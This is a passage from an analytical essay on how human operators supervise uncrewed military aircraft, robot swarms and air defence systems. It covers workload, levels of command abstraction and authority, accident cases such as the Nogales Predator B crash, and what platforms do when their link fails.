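Both versions are therefore better for comparing designs than for deciding how many platforms to give one person. The people who ran four to six robots were also busy 84 to 90 percent of the time, well above the 70 percent limit. They kept this up for eight minutes, which is little evidence that they could do so for a whole shift.

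Critics also object that fan-out ignores planning time, but they are only partly right. Olsen and Goodrich count the effort of planning a robot's next instruction, and they remark that programming an autonomous robot takes a tremendous amount of work. However, the formula leaves out work done before launch. If two people each spend three hours preparing a mission in which one operator supervises 38 platforms for an hour, the mission takes seven hours of human work, of which the formula includes only one.

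### Who settles the difference

Fan-out also doesn't measure what a platform does while it operates alone. A NATO research group on supervisory control, HFM-170, tried to describe this more fully. It began with a seven-dimension scale and later proposed a simpler model with two dimensions. The first, attentional demand, is close to Olsen and Goodrich's measure, and the second, performance scope, concerns how much the system can do.

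The second dimension is useful because attention alone does not distinguish simple platforms from those that make their own choices. A contact mine needs no attention because it can do only one thing. A reconnaissance aircraft that plans its own route around bad weather needs little because it makes choices that a crew would once have made. However, the group's ratings of real systems were largely one author's estimates, and the group adopted no single framework, so the model is better suited to describing systems than to measuring them.

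It is also useful to compare how often a platform's behaviour has to change with how often the operator intervenes. If a vehicle driving through a town adjusts its speed or path once a second, and its supervisor steps in five times an hour, the vehicle makes 3,595 of that hour's 3,600 adjustments itself. This doesn't matter if they are all small movements of the wheel, but if a dozen are choices between waiting behind a crowd and pushing through it, the supervisor may have wanted to make those choices. A large difference between the two rates is therefore a reason to find out which decisions the platform is making without the operator.

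### Too little to do

An operator with a single platform that needs ten seconds of effort every ten minutes is busy 1.7 percent of the time, far less than the operator can sustain. This can be a problem because people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour they were missing more of them. British Reaper crews spent two hours at a time at the controls, so their attention could have declined in the same way on a quiet flight.

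In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had people supervise a group of simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time, but this did not always harm their performance. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, and the second best, who scored one percent below the top performer, repeatedly looked away and checked back. Regular checking may be a more realistic aim than four hours of unbroken attention, provided nothing urgent happens between checks.

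An operator who notices a problem must then understand it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with different amounts of help from an expert system, from none to full automation, and then made the system fail. People who had relied on automation took longer to decide afterwards. They had kept up with the individual facts about as well as those who worked by hand, but had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through the information to passively watching it.

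Chen and colleagues summarise an experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which people managed faults in a simulated system with help from an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The aid improved performance overall, but about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those with the most automation were worse at taking over by hand afterwards. Manzey's group recommended medium levels of automation where operators need to keep their manual skills.

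Slow recovery also reduces fan-out. If an operator returning to a platform needs 30 seconds to rebuild an understanding of its situation, the interaction effort rises from 10 seconds to 40. With 590 seconds of neglect tolerance and no link delay, fan-out drops from 60 to about 16. Long periods of neglect make high fan-out possible but also slow each return, so designers cannot increase neglect tolerance and assume that interaction effort will stay constant.

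### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest field test of one person supervising many platforms was part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021, small drones and ground robots searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

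On the main days of data collection, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander handled in the same way. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and gave orders such as to survey a building. Software picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and the vehicles planned their own routes. The team had also prepared mission plans that the commander could start in stages.

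The commander therefore mostly supervised groups. If 90 vehicles form six groups and each group needs ten seconds of attention a minute, the commander is fully occupied, yet each vehicle gets an average of only two thirds of a second a minute. The commander could follow the progress of a building survey and inspect one vehicle when something went wrong, but could not monitor every vehicle individually.

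Sensors on the commander's body and in the room fed software that estimated workload every five seconds. Only 3.2 percent of the 12,181 estimates counted as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The commanders' own ratings, given roughly every ten minutes, were also modest, with averages between 22 and 37 out of 100 for the shifts from November 11 to 14.

The overload figure is less reliable than it looks. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers took visual workload from a model of a different task, although the commander's work was largely visual. The noise meter, used in estimating mental and auditory load, failed during every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people watched the vehicles for safety and changed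 their batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

The trial establishes that two experts could run missions of one to three and a half hours with a swarm of this size. The enemy consisted mostly of printed tags and radio beacons, so the trial is weaker evidence about a fight in which many groups run into different trouble at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, tested at five urban ranges over four years. Its developers asked whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

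Operators can manage fewer simulated weapons when each one may need its own decision. Chen and colleagues report a study by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain in which operators could manage up to 16 missiles in flight before their performance fell. Earlier studies had found a similar limit of 17 aircraft for air traffic controllers. The missile result is compatible with one commander controlling a hundred robots, because the missile operators had to choose which missile to redirect, while the swarm commander could leave the choice of individual robots to software.

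### Constant contact, seconds to decide

The idea that frequent exchange gives control is harder to apply to air defence crews. They often sit near their radar and launchers, or aboard the same ship, so distance and link delay matter little. Their screens update constantly. The system detects an aircraft or missile, classifies it and may recommend an attack, which the crew approves or stops.

The time available can be very short. Suppose a missile flying at 700 metres a second comes over the horizon 28 kilometres from a ship, 40 seconds before impact. The ship has to intercept it at least seven kilometres away, a distance the missile reaches after 30 seconds. If the radar needs eight seconds to establish a reliable track and the interceptor takes ten to reach the missile, the crew has 12 seconds. Giving them another 30 seconds would require detecting the missile 21 kilometres farther away.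 A screen that updates every second can show the crew 12 new pictures in that time, but they still don't have time for a 30-second radio call.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that automation has moved crews from active control to passive supervision and left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Their reasons include speed, the complexity of the systems' tasks and the demands on the crew.

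Three of the incidents they examine went wrong in different ways. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The ship's recorded data showed it climbing, so the system had supplied the right information and people under great stress had misread or misreported it.

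In March 2003, an American Patriot system near the border between Iraq and Kuwait wrongly classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet. The crew could have chosen not to fire, but their main evidence was the system's wrong classification.

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. A Revolutionary Guard commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. Iranian investigators also found that the crew had not realigned the unit's radar after moving it, so aircraft appeared to come from the wrong direction. If Iran's accounts of its own failure are right, the operator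 was receiving fresh data throughout, but the directions it showed were wrong by more than 100 degrees.

More frequent updates from the system would probably have prevented none of these deaths. The *Vincennes* crew needed someone to check the altitude trend again, the Patriot crew needed independent evidence of what the aircraft was, and the Iranian operator needed a correctly aligned radar and a working line to his superiors. Bode and Watts name three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack, besides the power to abort it: operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation sufficiently, and be able to question the system's judgment instead of trusting it too much. Frequent exchange helps operators understand the situation if the data are right, but does little to help them understand the system. It can also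 make them less able to question the system's judgment when every update repeats the same mistake.

The study's detailed cases are all failures, so it cannot show how often crews fail. At least 89 countries' armed forces use air defence systems, and a crew that rightly stops an attack seldom makes the news. Bode and Watts also wrote the study partly to support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Defenders of these systems have a strong reply for the missile in the example above, because it would kill the crew before they could finish a phone call. That reply is much weaker for an airliner at normal cruising speed. At 250 metres a second, an aircraft 28 kilometres away would take almost two minutes to reach the ship, which is long enough to check whether it is climbing.

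## Abstraction: from steering to stating goals

An operator who can rarely contact a platform has to convey more in each message. Abstraction is the level at which the operator states a command, ranging from a movement of the controls to a goal.

Suppose an army wants to know whether trucks can cross a bridge 60 kilometres away. An uncrewed aircraft flying at 40 metres a second takes 25 minutes to get there, and its operator can state the job at five levels of abstraction.

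| Level | What the operator commands | What the aircraft handles itself | Commands on the way there | What can go wrong unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control movements | Stick left, more throttle | Only the motors that move its controls | About 4,500, at three a second | A fault that no camera or gauge shows |
| Heading and height | Fly east at 1,500 metres | Staying level, on heading and at height | About 25, one a minute | Wind carries it sideways |
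| Waypoints | Fly through these five points and photograph the last | Holding the route between points | Five, or one list before takeoff | A coordinate is wrong |
| Named task | Photograph this bridge | Route, height and camera angle | One | The picture misses the damaged part |
| Goal with constraints | Find out by 14:00 whether trucks can cross, and stay south of the railway | What evidence to collect, and how | One | The evidence answers a different question |

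At the lowest level, the operator closes every control loop, including the one that keeps the wings level. An autopilot that holds heading and height takes over the fastest loops, but a crosswind of five metres a second still pushes the aircraft 300 metres off its line every minute, even when heading and height are correct. With waypoints, the aircraft also corrects for the wind. It flies accurately to whatever point the operator enters, but an error of 0.01 degrees in latitude puts that point 1.1 kilometres from the intended location. The Global Hawk that ran off its runway was following a plan of this kind.

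When an operator assigns a named task, the software chooses the waypoints. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a chapter for a NATO report, breaks a task called "Overfly target" into steps such as getting an aircraft airborne, flying to the target and photographing it. Each step can be done in different ways. "Get airborne" might mean taking off or taking over an aircraft that is already flying, so a short command may not even specify which aircraft does the job.

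In Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, a subordinate given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome, while one given a goal must achieve it by any available means. If fog covers a bridge, an aircraft given the task of photographing it can take a picture of the fog and report success. An aircraft given the goal behind that task might wait, fly lower, or watch for trucks arriving on the far bank. Constraints rule out means the operator would not accept.

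### Slow loops and short messages

The crossover model explains why higher levels of control tolerate more delay. With the usual safety margin, the longest total delay a control loop can tolerate is 0.785 divided by its correction speed in radians a second. Levelling the wings at 3 radians a second allows about a quarter of a second, which the operator's own reaction time uses up. Correcting a heading at 0.2 allows nearly four seconds, and correcting a slow drift off the route at 0.02 allows 39. A satellite delay that makes it impossible to level the wings remotely therefore hardly affects the other two tasks.

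Once the aircraft holds its own route, delay matters little except for an order to stop, which is just as urgent at every level.

Abstract commands also need very little bandwidth. If each control movement takes 40 bits, 4,500 of them take 180,000 bits. Five waypoints might take 500 bits and a named task 50. The savings are larger still for data sent back to the operator. Steering requires live video, which at three megabits a second comes to 4.5 billion bits over the flight, whereas the named task can end with a single photograph of perhaps ten million bits.

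Fifty bits can direct 25 minutes of flying only because the aircraft already carries a map and a library of tasks, and the message selects a task from the library. Everything else about the flight comes from the library, including choices the operator has never looked at.

### Errors of interpretation

An operator who steers the wrong way sees the mistake in the next picture. But when the operator states a goal, such as "photograph this bridge", the aircraft can fly every leg perfectly and still do the wrong job if the software does something other than what the operator meant. The operator may not find out until the photograph arrives. By then the aircraft has flown 60 kilometres and the information may be needed at once.

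The operator also gives up control over the intermediate steps. The route may pass over a village where people hear the engine and guess what is coming. Nobody chose to alert them, and an operator who sees only "task in progress" has no reason to object. In return, the platform requires less attention, and its operator no longer makes the aircraft-handling errors that were common in the accident records. This is a good trade for a routine job whose meaning is obvious.

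### Abstraction, autonomy and authority

The level at which an operator commands a machine does not always match the machine's degree of autonomy. An aircraft that can plan its own route is still under low-level command if its operator chooses to enter every waypoint. A simple machine can accept the high-level command "photograph this bridge" if an engineer has stored a fixed sequence of movements under that name, but it cannot adapt if something blocks its path.

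The best-known scale of automation does not separate these things. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978 in a study of undersea vehicles, which have some of the slowest links of all. In simplified form, its ten levels are:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
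6. It carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The scale is a useful summary, but it combines the narrowing of options, the need for permission and the duty to report. An aircraft that acts without asking but fully explains every step sits at level 7, while one that waits for approval but explains nothing sits at level 5, although its operator may understand far less of what is going on. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated*, object that automation on this scale communicates less as it becomes more autonomous, until it is a silent black box. They add that older models assume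 a single automated system at a single level, while real operators work with several at once.

Miller's objection is that the scale describes who may decide but not what they decide about. An autopilot that corrects the height and reports it afterwards is at level 7, and so is an aircraft that picks its own target and reports it afterwards. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had improved on the scale by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Miller thought these categories still too coarse. His chapter describes delegation along three dimensions:

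- Abstraction is how high in the hierarchy of tasks the delegated task stands.
- Authority is how far the subordinate may decide and act without the supervisor.
- Aggregation is which resources the subordinate may use, from a single sensor to a whole group of aircraft.

Authority has seven grades. With full authority, the subordinate does not have to report. In the next three grades, it must report, accept being overridden, or wait for approval. In the two below those, it may only recommend a plan or only comment on the supervisor's plan. In the last, the supervisor delegates nothing. The grade can differ from one step to the next. The aircraft in Miller's example needs approval to take off, has full authority over the flight to the target, and may only recommend how to take the photograph. Authority over resources works the same way, so a system might be free to use the company's drone but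 have to ask for the battalion's.

This is much more useful than a single number because it lets a commander assign a broad task while keeping control of one decision within it. In Miller's example, a person must always approve the release of a weapon, however abstract the surrounding task.

However, operators may have much less control in practice than their formal level of authority suggests. Miller warns that an override can come too late or can itself make the system unstable. If the time for a veto runs out before operators notice a problem, the automation has close to full authority. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators' lapses lasted far longer on average than the time one group had for a veto.

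### Control over the length of an episode

Miller's dimensions describe an arrangement at one moment, but an operator may set a goal, check a detail and take over the camera within a few minutes. Lundberg and Johansson developed the Joint Control Framework to describe such episodes. It has six levels of cognitive control, which concern what people or machines perceive, decide and do.

| Level | What it concerns | In the bridge example |
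|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | A routine survey, or preparation for a retreat |
| 5. Effects | The overall purpose | Getting the trucks across the river |
| 4. Values | Measures and trade-offs | Risk to the aircraft against a better picture |
| 3. Generic | Plans and procedures that fit many cases | The usual way to survey a bridge |
| 2. Implementations | The plan fitted to this case | This aircraft, this route, at this hour |
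| 1. Physical | Particular objects and their properties | The aircraft's speed, a hole in the road |

The top two levels cover why, the middle two what, and the bottom two how. An analyst draws the six levels as parallel lines, like a musical score, with time running from left to right. The analyst then marks the points on the lines where someone can perceive something about the process, decide, or act on it.

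Lundberg and Johansson worked through two episodes. In the first, set in a simulated airport tower, a controller clears an aircraft to land. The controller reads its position and call sign from the radar, checks the wind and looks along the runway. All this information is at the physical level, but it supports decisions at higher levels, including recognising that the aircraft is ready to land. The controller has to work out unaided what the details mean.

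The second episode comes from a design for managing drone traffic over a city. A heat map shows the operator how congested the airspace is, and the operator sets a limit on congestion. The software then lets fewer drones take off. The operator perceives, decides and acts at the level of values, which makes the work easy until they doubt the map. They then have to check individual drones to see what produced the colours, and can overrule the software on individual flights.

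A score of the bridge flight would show what the task's name leaves out. If the aircraft settles its route in the second minute and the operator first sees a picture in the twenty-fifth, the score shows 23 minutes in which the software may have changed the route repeatedly without anyone being able to perceive it. The order of the marks also shows whether a decision followed the relevant perception, which makes it feedback control, or came before it and relied on a forecast, as any flight plan does.

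The framework describes control but sets no standard for how much is enough. Its creators had not measured how hard it is to apply or tried it in a complete design project. It is still better than Sheridan's scale for finding decisions that no person takes part in, because the scale gives one number for a whole episode, during which the level of automation may change every minute.

### Calling plays

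Miller and his colleagues built an interface called Playbook, based on the way a sports coach calls a play by name and the players, who have all practised it, fill in the details. The operator and the software share a model of the available tasks. The operator can name a play and leave the details to the software, or specify as many of its steps as they like. In one mission-planning prototype, an operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections.

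In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the interface, they could call automated plays, send robots to waypoints by hand, or do both.

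In the first experiment, the opponent was unpredictable, sometimes attacking and sometimes defending. The delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions. In the second experiment, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and whether a play could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces were better with four robots, but not with eight.

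A likely explanation is that an operator of eight robots has no time to choose between levels. The experiments are good evidence that a mixture of levels works better than a single level when the operator has time to spare. However, a game with simulated robots and clear rules suits plays about as well as any environment can, since its designers know in advance roughly what can happen.

Sooner or later in battle, no play will fit. Operators who rely on plays may then call a poor one anyway, or may have forgotten how to manage without them. In 2010, Tyler Shaw, Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested this with three simulated aircraft and three levels of delegation. Partway through, an unexpected event occurred that the plays handled badly and that required manual control. Participants who had the most abstract plays and could also return to manual control performed best overall and responded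 fastest to the unexpected event.

This result is encouraging, and a little surprising given how badly people often take back control from automation. Perhaps the plays left the operators enough attention to notice that something was wrong. But they had only recently learned manual control, and the event clearly called for it. An operator who has called plays for six months may be much slower to switch to it, particularly if the play almost fits the situation.

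### Uncrewed wingmen

A fighter pilot directing another aircraft has even less time for steering than a RoboFlag player, because the pilot must also fly their own aircraft. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone built by General Atomics. *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US Air Force, the software company Autonodyne and others demonstrated remote command of an MQ-20 from an F-35, also with a tablet, over a data link that reaches beyond the line of sight.

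The Air Force has since moved on to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets it is developing to accompany its fighters. Crewed fighters flew beside them in the summer of 2026 but did not control them, D'Urso (2026) notes in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. In early October, an F-22 pilot controlled one for the first time, using what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives" to tell a single YFQ-44A Fury what to do next. Software aboard the Fury determined how to fly it, turning the directives into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time, Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

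A month later, in a test of what the software can do between directives, Shield AI's Hivemind flew several of the uncrewed jets in formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Keeping formation takes constant small corrections, the sort of control loop that belongs on board.

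These flights show that it is technically possible for a pilot to control a fast jet at the task level from another cockpit. They are weaker evidence of how well the pilot and software agree on what a directive means. "High-level" could cover a named manoeuvre, a task or a goal, which place very different demands on interpretation. A test with one uncrewed aircraft and a simulated opponent also leaves little room for ambiguity. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft of this kind by 2032, so directives will have to work in harder cases.

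### One command, two meanings

HFM-322, a NATO workshop on meaningful human control, listed among its top concerns the mismatch between what an operator means by a command and how the machine interprets it. Even commands near the bottom of the abstraction scale have this problem. "Fly at 1,500 metres" can mean above sea level or above the ground, and over a plateau 400 metres high the two differ by that much. Pilots memorise the few such ambiguities, but a library of tasks contains many more, and a software update can change them.

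*Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, by Dudek and Schulte of the German armed forces' university in Munich, helps show where the mismatch arises. It defines a task by its action, target, success criteria and constraints. The software stores every target as a point, a moving point, a line or an area.

Suppose the bridge is 300 metres long and the software stores it as a single point at the middle. With the camera zoomed in, the picture shows only about a third of the bridge. The picture is sharp and centred, so the software registers a success, even though a span has collapsed at the eastern end, outside the frame. No component has failed, but the aircraft photographed a coordinate when the operator had asked about a crossing.

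A more capable program could avoid many such errors by recognising a bridge and photographing all of it, but it would also encourage operators to give vaguer commands. The meaning of "Find out whether trucks can cross" depends on which trucks, how heavily loaded they are and how soon they must cross, which a fellow officer would know from the morning's briefing. If the machine handles most vague orders correctly, operators will find it harder to notice when it misinterprets one.

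### Previews, constraints, questions and manual control

A plan preview shows the operator what the software is about to do. Dudek and Schulte recommend describing the intended chain of actions at this point, while it is still easy to correct. A preview of the bridge flight could show the route over the village and a frame around the middle of the bridge, and the operator would probably object to both.

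Reading previews takes time, though. If a pilot directs four aircraft, each gets a new task every two minutes and each preview takes 20 seconds to read, previews alone occupy 67 percent of the pilot's time. That is close to the level at which operators' performance fell in the studies Cummings and Mitchell cite, and it doesn't include the time the pilot spends on their own instruments. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation cannot save people effort if they have to be aware of everything it is doing and why. What they need to be told depends on what they delegated. For the bridge, a preview might mention only the choices that depart from the usual method. Somebody still has to decide beforehand what counts as a departure, and Lundberg and Johansson point out that always providing the right information at the right time would require perfect anticipation.

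Once the operator has set a constraint, it requires no further attention and still applies when nobody is watching. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller distinguishes states or actions to avoid from ones the plan must include. A constraint is reliable only if the aircraft can measure whether it is complying. "Stay two kilometres from any village" is usable if the map is right, but "don't alarm the villagers" isn't. Constraints also cover only what someone anticipated, and if the operator adds too many, no plan will satisfy them all.

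For wishes that are not absolute, Miller proposes a policy, which assigns points to good and bad outcomes so that the software can choose the plan with the highest total. Suppose a photograph on time earns ten points, flying close to the border loses six, and every extra ten minutes in the air loses one. The direct route along the border scores four. A detour that adds 40 minutes but still arrives on time scores six, so the aircraft takes the detour. If the operator had set the border risk at three points, the direct route would have scored seven and the aircraft would have taken it. Few commanders could say whether the risk should count for three points or six, so a policy can look much more exact than the commander's intention.

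The machine can take on some of the burden by questioning the operator. In Miller's scheme, a subordinate that cannot carry out an instruction must report this. Dudek and Schulte want the software to check whether each task is plausible when the pilot creates it, and to offer alternatives if it isn't feasible. This works well for contradictions, such as a target too far away to reach with the available fuel. It doesn't help when the software misreads a feasible command, because nothing triggers a question. The operator can also give a wrong answer, as the remote assistant did when the Waymo car asked about the school bus.

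Dudek and Schulte's list of feedback measures is a design proposal, and they had not yet tested how the different kinds affect pilots' performance. Experiments better support letting operators drop to a lower level, as in RoboFlag and the test with plays that did not fit. For example, an operator who dislikes the framing of the bridge can take over the camera for ten seconds without explaining the problem to the software.

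That freedom depends on the link and on practice. An army that chose task-level commands because its link carries only a few hundred bits a second cannot switch to steering by video when a task goes wrong. If the total delay is two seconds, the operator can still change a heading or move a waypoint, but cannot fly by hand. Designers therefore need to provide the lowest level of control that will work when the link is poor, usually waypoints, and operators need to practise using it. For the bridge flight, a few measurable constraints, a brief preview of anything unusual and the ability to move a waypoint would help the operator catch most of the errors described here. The operator might still miss the collapsed span unless somebody looks at the photograph and notices that part of the bridge is missing.

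## Continuity and robustness: what happens when the link fails

An operator can move a waypoint or take over a camera only while the link works. When it fails, the outcome depends mostly on what the operator believes about the platform and what the platform does without instructions. Breaks in control differ in both respects and in how the operator regains control.

| Break | What the operator believes | What the platform does | How the operator regains control |
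|---|---|---|---|
| Short dropout | The platform is carrying on as before | Keeps to its last command or autopilot setting | The signal returns, and the operator compares the new picture with the expected one |
| Long loss of link | Contact has gone, and the platform is probably following its lost-link plan | Follows a response that somebody chose earlier | Someone restores the link, or waits for the platform where the plan ends |
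| Handover between operators | The new station has the right settings | Obeys whichever station has control, with that station's settings | The crew compares settings and corrects the mismatch |
| Link with false or stale data | Everything is normal | Responds to commands based on a wrong picture | Somebody notices a contradiction and checks it against another source |

A link failure is most dangerous when the operator receives false or stale data, because nothing prompts them to look for a fault. They may go on steering by a frozen picture, whereas a blank screen would make them start trying to find the platform.

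### The Predator B at Nogales

The 2006 crash of a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, involved a frozen display, a bad handover and a lost link in quick succession. The aircraft was flying at night for US Customs and Border Protection. Its pilot sat at one of two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the other. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes how the pilot's console locked up. During a lock-up, some readings could update slowly or the whole display could freeze without a fault message, so the pilot had to notice that numbers had stopped changing. Consoles had locked up 16 times in the previous four months, according to FlightGlobal's *NTSB issues recommendations to FAA on operating UAVs*.

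The pilot switched control to the camera console, as the design allowed, and the engine stopped. While the console ran the camera, the middle position of one of its levers locked the iris, but once the console controlled the aircraft, the same position cut off the fuel. Pilots had a checklist that required them to match the levers before switching, but this pilot later said that he had been in a "hurry" and had not done so, according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*.

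He could see that the aircraft was losing height, but not why. The camera console's main display did not normally show engine data, because camera operators don't use it. An alarm sounded, but every fault triggered the same tone, and a technician who heard it thought that they had lost a satellite connection. The pilot found it hard to tell whether the second console had frozen too. It had not, and the investigators concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the failure.

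Instead, he sent the aircraft to its lost-link plan, a loop of points it would fly by itself until contact returned. Without an engine, it could only glide. It had already shut down its satellite link to save battery power, and it soon sank too low for the ground station's radio to reach. It crashed within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody.

The investigators reasonably gave the skipped checklist as part of the probable cause, but a checklist is weak protection when a frozen screen has just put the pilot in a hurry. A change proposed after the crash would block any transfer while the levers did not match, and it would work however rushed the pilot was. The investigators could not assess this change because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details.

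### Tracking a platform through gaps

During a dropout, the operator must estimate the platform's position from the last messages that arrived. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) worked out how many messages can go missing before such estimates become useless. They studied the Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts what a system will do next and corrects the prediction with each measurement. If a measurement is lost, the filter keeps the uncorrected prediction, which becomes more uncertain.

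Suppose that without measurements the error grows by a factor a at each step, and that every message has the same chance of arriving, whatever happened to the one before. The average squared error stays bounded only if the share of messages that arrive exceeds

1 − 1/a²

If a is 1.25, at least 36 percent of the messages have to arrive.

The formula combines the damage a gap does with how rare it is. Each further lost message multiplies the squared error by 1.25², or about 1.56. If 40 percent of messages arrive, each further loss also multiplies the chance of a gap that long by 0.6. The product is 0.94, so longer gaps add less and less to the average. If only 30 percent arrive, the product is 1.09, so longer gaps add more and more, and the average grows without limit. In a simulation, Sinopoli and colleagues found that going from 30 to 40 percent cut the error roughly a thousandfold. The labels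 on their plots give lower percentages than the text, so the formula is more reliable than this example. They had an exact threshold only for some systems, and *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) extended the result to a very general class.

The share of messages that must arrive depends on how fast the error grows. If the error doubles at each step, 75 percent must get through, but if it grows by two percent, four percent are enough. An aircraft whose autopilot holds its course needs even fewer, because uncertainty about its position grows at a roughly steady rate. In that case a is 1 and the threshold is zero, so any steady rate of messages, however low, keeps the average error bounded, though the bound may be several kilometres. Onboard stabilisation therefore protects the operator against lost messages as well as delay.

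Real links seldom lose messages independently, because a hill or a jammer blocks many in a row. *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* (2014) describes such links by a failure rate, the chance that a working link fails at the next step, and a recovery rate, the chance that a failed link comes back. If the error in estimating the platform's state grows by a factor of 1.25 at each step without a message, the recovery rate must exceed 36 percent to keep the average squared error bounded. A link that works 90 percent of the time but has only a ten percent chance of recovering at each step fails this test. Its gaps last ten steps on average, long enough for the average squared error to grow without limit. For an operator, the length of the gaps can matter more than the share of messages that get through.

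The figure of 36 percent also depends on the choice of average. Censi (2009) showed in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* that the average error, without squaring, stays bounded if more than 1 − 1/a of the messages arrive, which is 20 percent here. Some other measures have no threshold. Squaring gives great weight to rare, enormous errors, which is sensible if one such error would cause a collision. But the 36 percent threshold is not a dividing line between useless links and good ones.

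The theorem concerns estimation, but an operator who knows exactly where a vehicle is still cannot correct it if the commands fail to arrive. Sinopoli and colleagues also count a message as lost if it arrives too late to use. Their filter always detects which messages are missing, whereas the console at Nogales did not show the pilot when its readings had stopped updating.

### Deciding in advance what the platform should do

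Someone has to decide in advance what the platform will do if it loses its link for a long time. Designers usually offer some of five responses.

| Response | Reasonable if | Goes wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The link will soon return | The fault is permanent, and the platform uses up the fuel it needed to get home |
| Return | The way back is clear and navigation works | Other aircraft have moved onto the route |
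| Land or stop | The place below is safe and friendly | People are there, or an enemy can collect the platform |
| Continue | The task needs no further judgment | The situation has changed |
| Abort | Ending the task does less harm than finishing it | Soldiers are depending on it |

Each response depends on a guess about why the link failed and what the surroundings will be like at the time. Suppose nine lost links in ten come back, after ten minutes on average, and the tenth never does. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that the loss is permanent has risen from 10 percent to 23 percent, and after half an hour it is 69 percent, so it makes sense to hold for a while and then return. But somebody has to decide before takeoff how long the aircraft will wait, without knowing whether a hill or a broken antenna will cause the loss.

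A pre-set response, like a fire-and-forget weapon, relies on knowledge that goes out of date, but the operator can revise the response for as long as the link lasts. In practice, crews may not do so. The NTSB letter describes a Predator B pilot who entered a lost-link altitude at the start of a mission and left it unchanged when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. The pilot had not understood that if the link failed, the aircraft would descend, possibly out of its approved airspace, and that the lower altitude would make contact harder to recover.

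The investigators found that there was no standard, safety-based method for choosing the lost-link routes, and that planners did not take enough care to keep them away from towns. If contact never returned, the aircraft would circle until its fuel ran out and crash somewhere along the route. The investigators recommended that the plan instead end in a zone where a crash would be safe.

A good lost-link plan is also useless if the platform doesn't start it. In August 2010, a Navy Fire Scout lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to its airfield, but because of a software fault it flew on for 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

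In September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan that was heading for the border with Tajikistan. A fighter pilot fired a missile that destroyed its engine. The Reaper's crew then regained the link and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Shooting down an uninhabited aircraft kills no one on board, so it is an acceptable last resort, but only where a fighter is close enough.

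### Two dozen boats on one network

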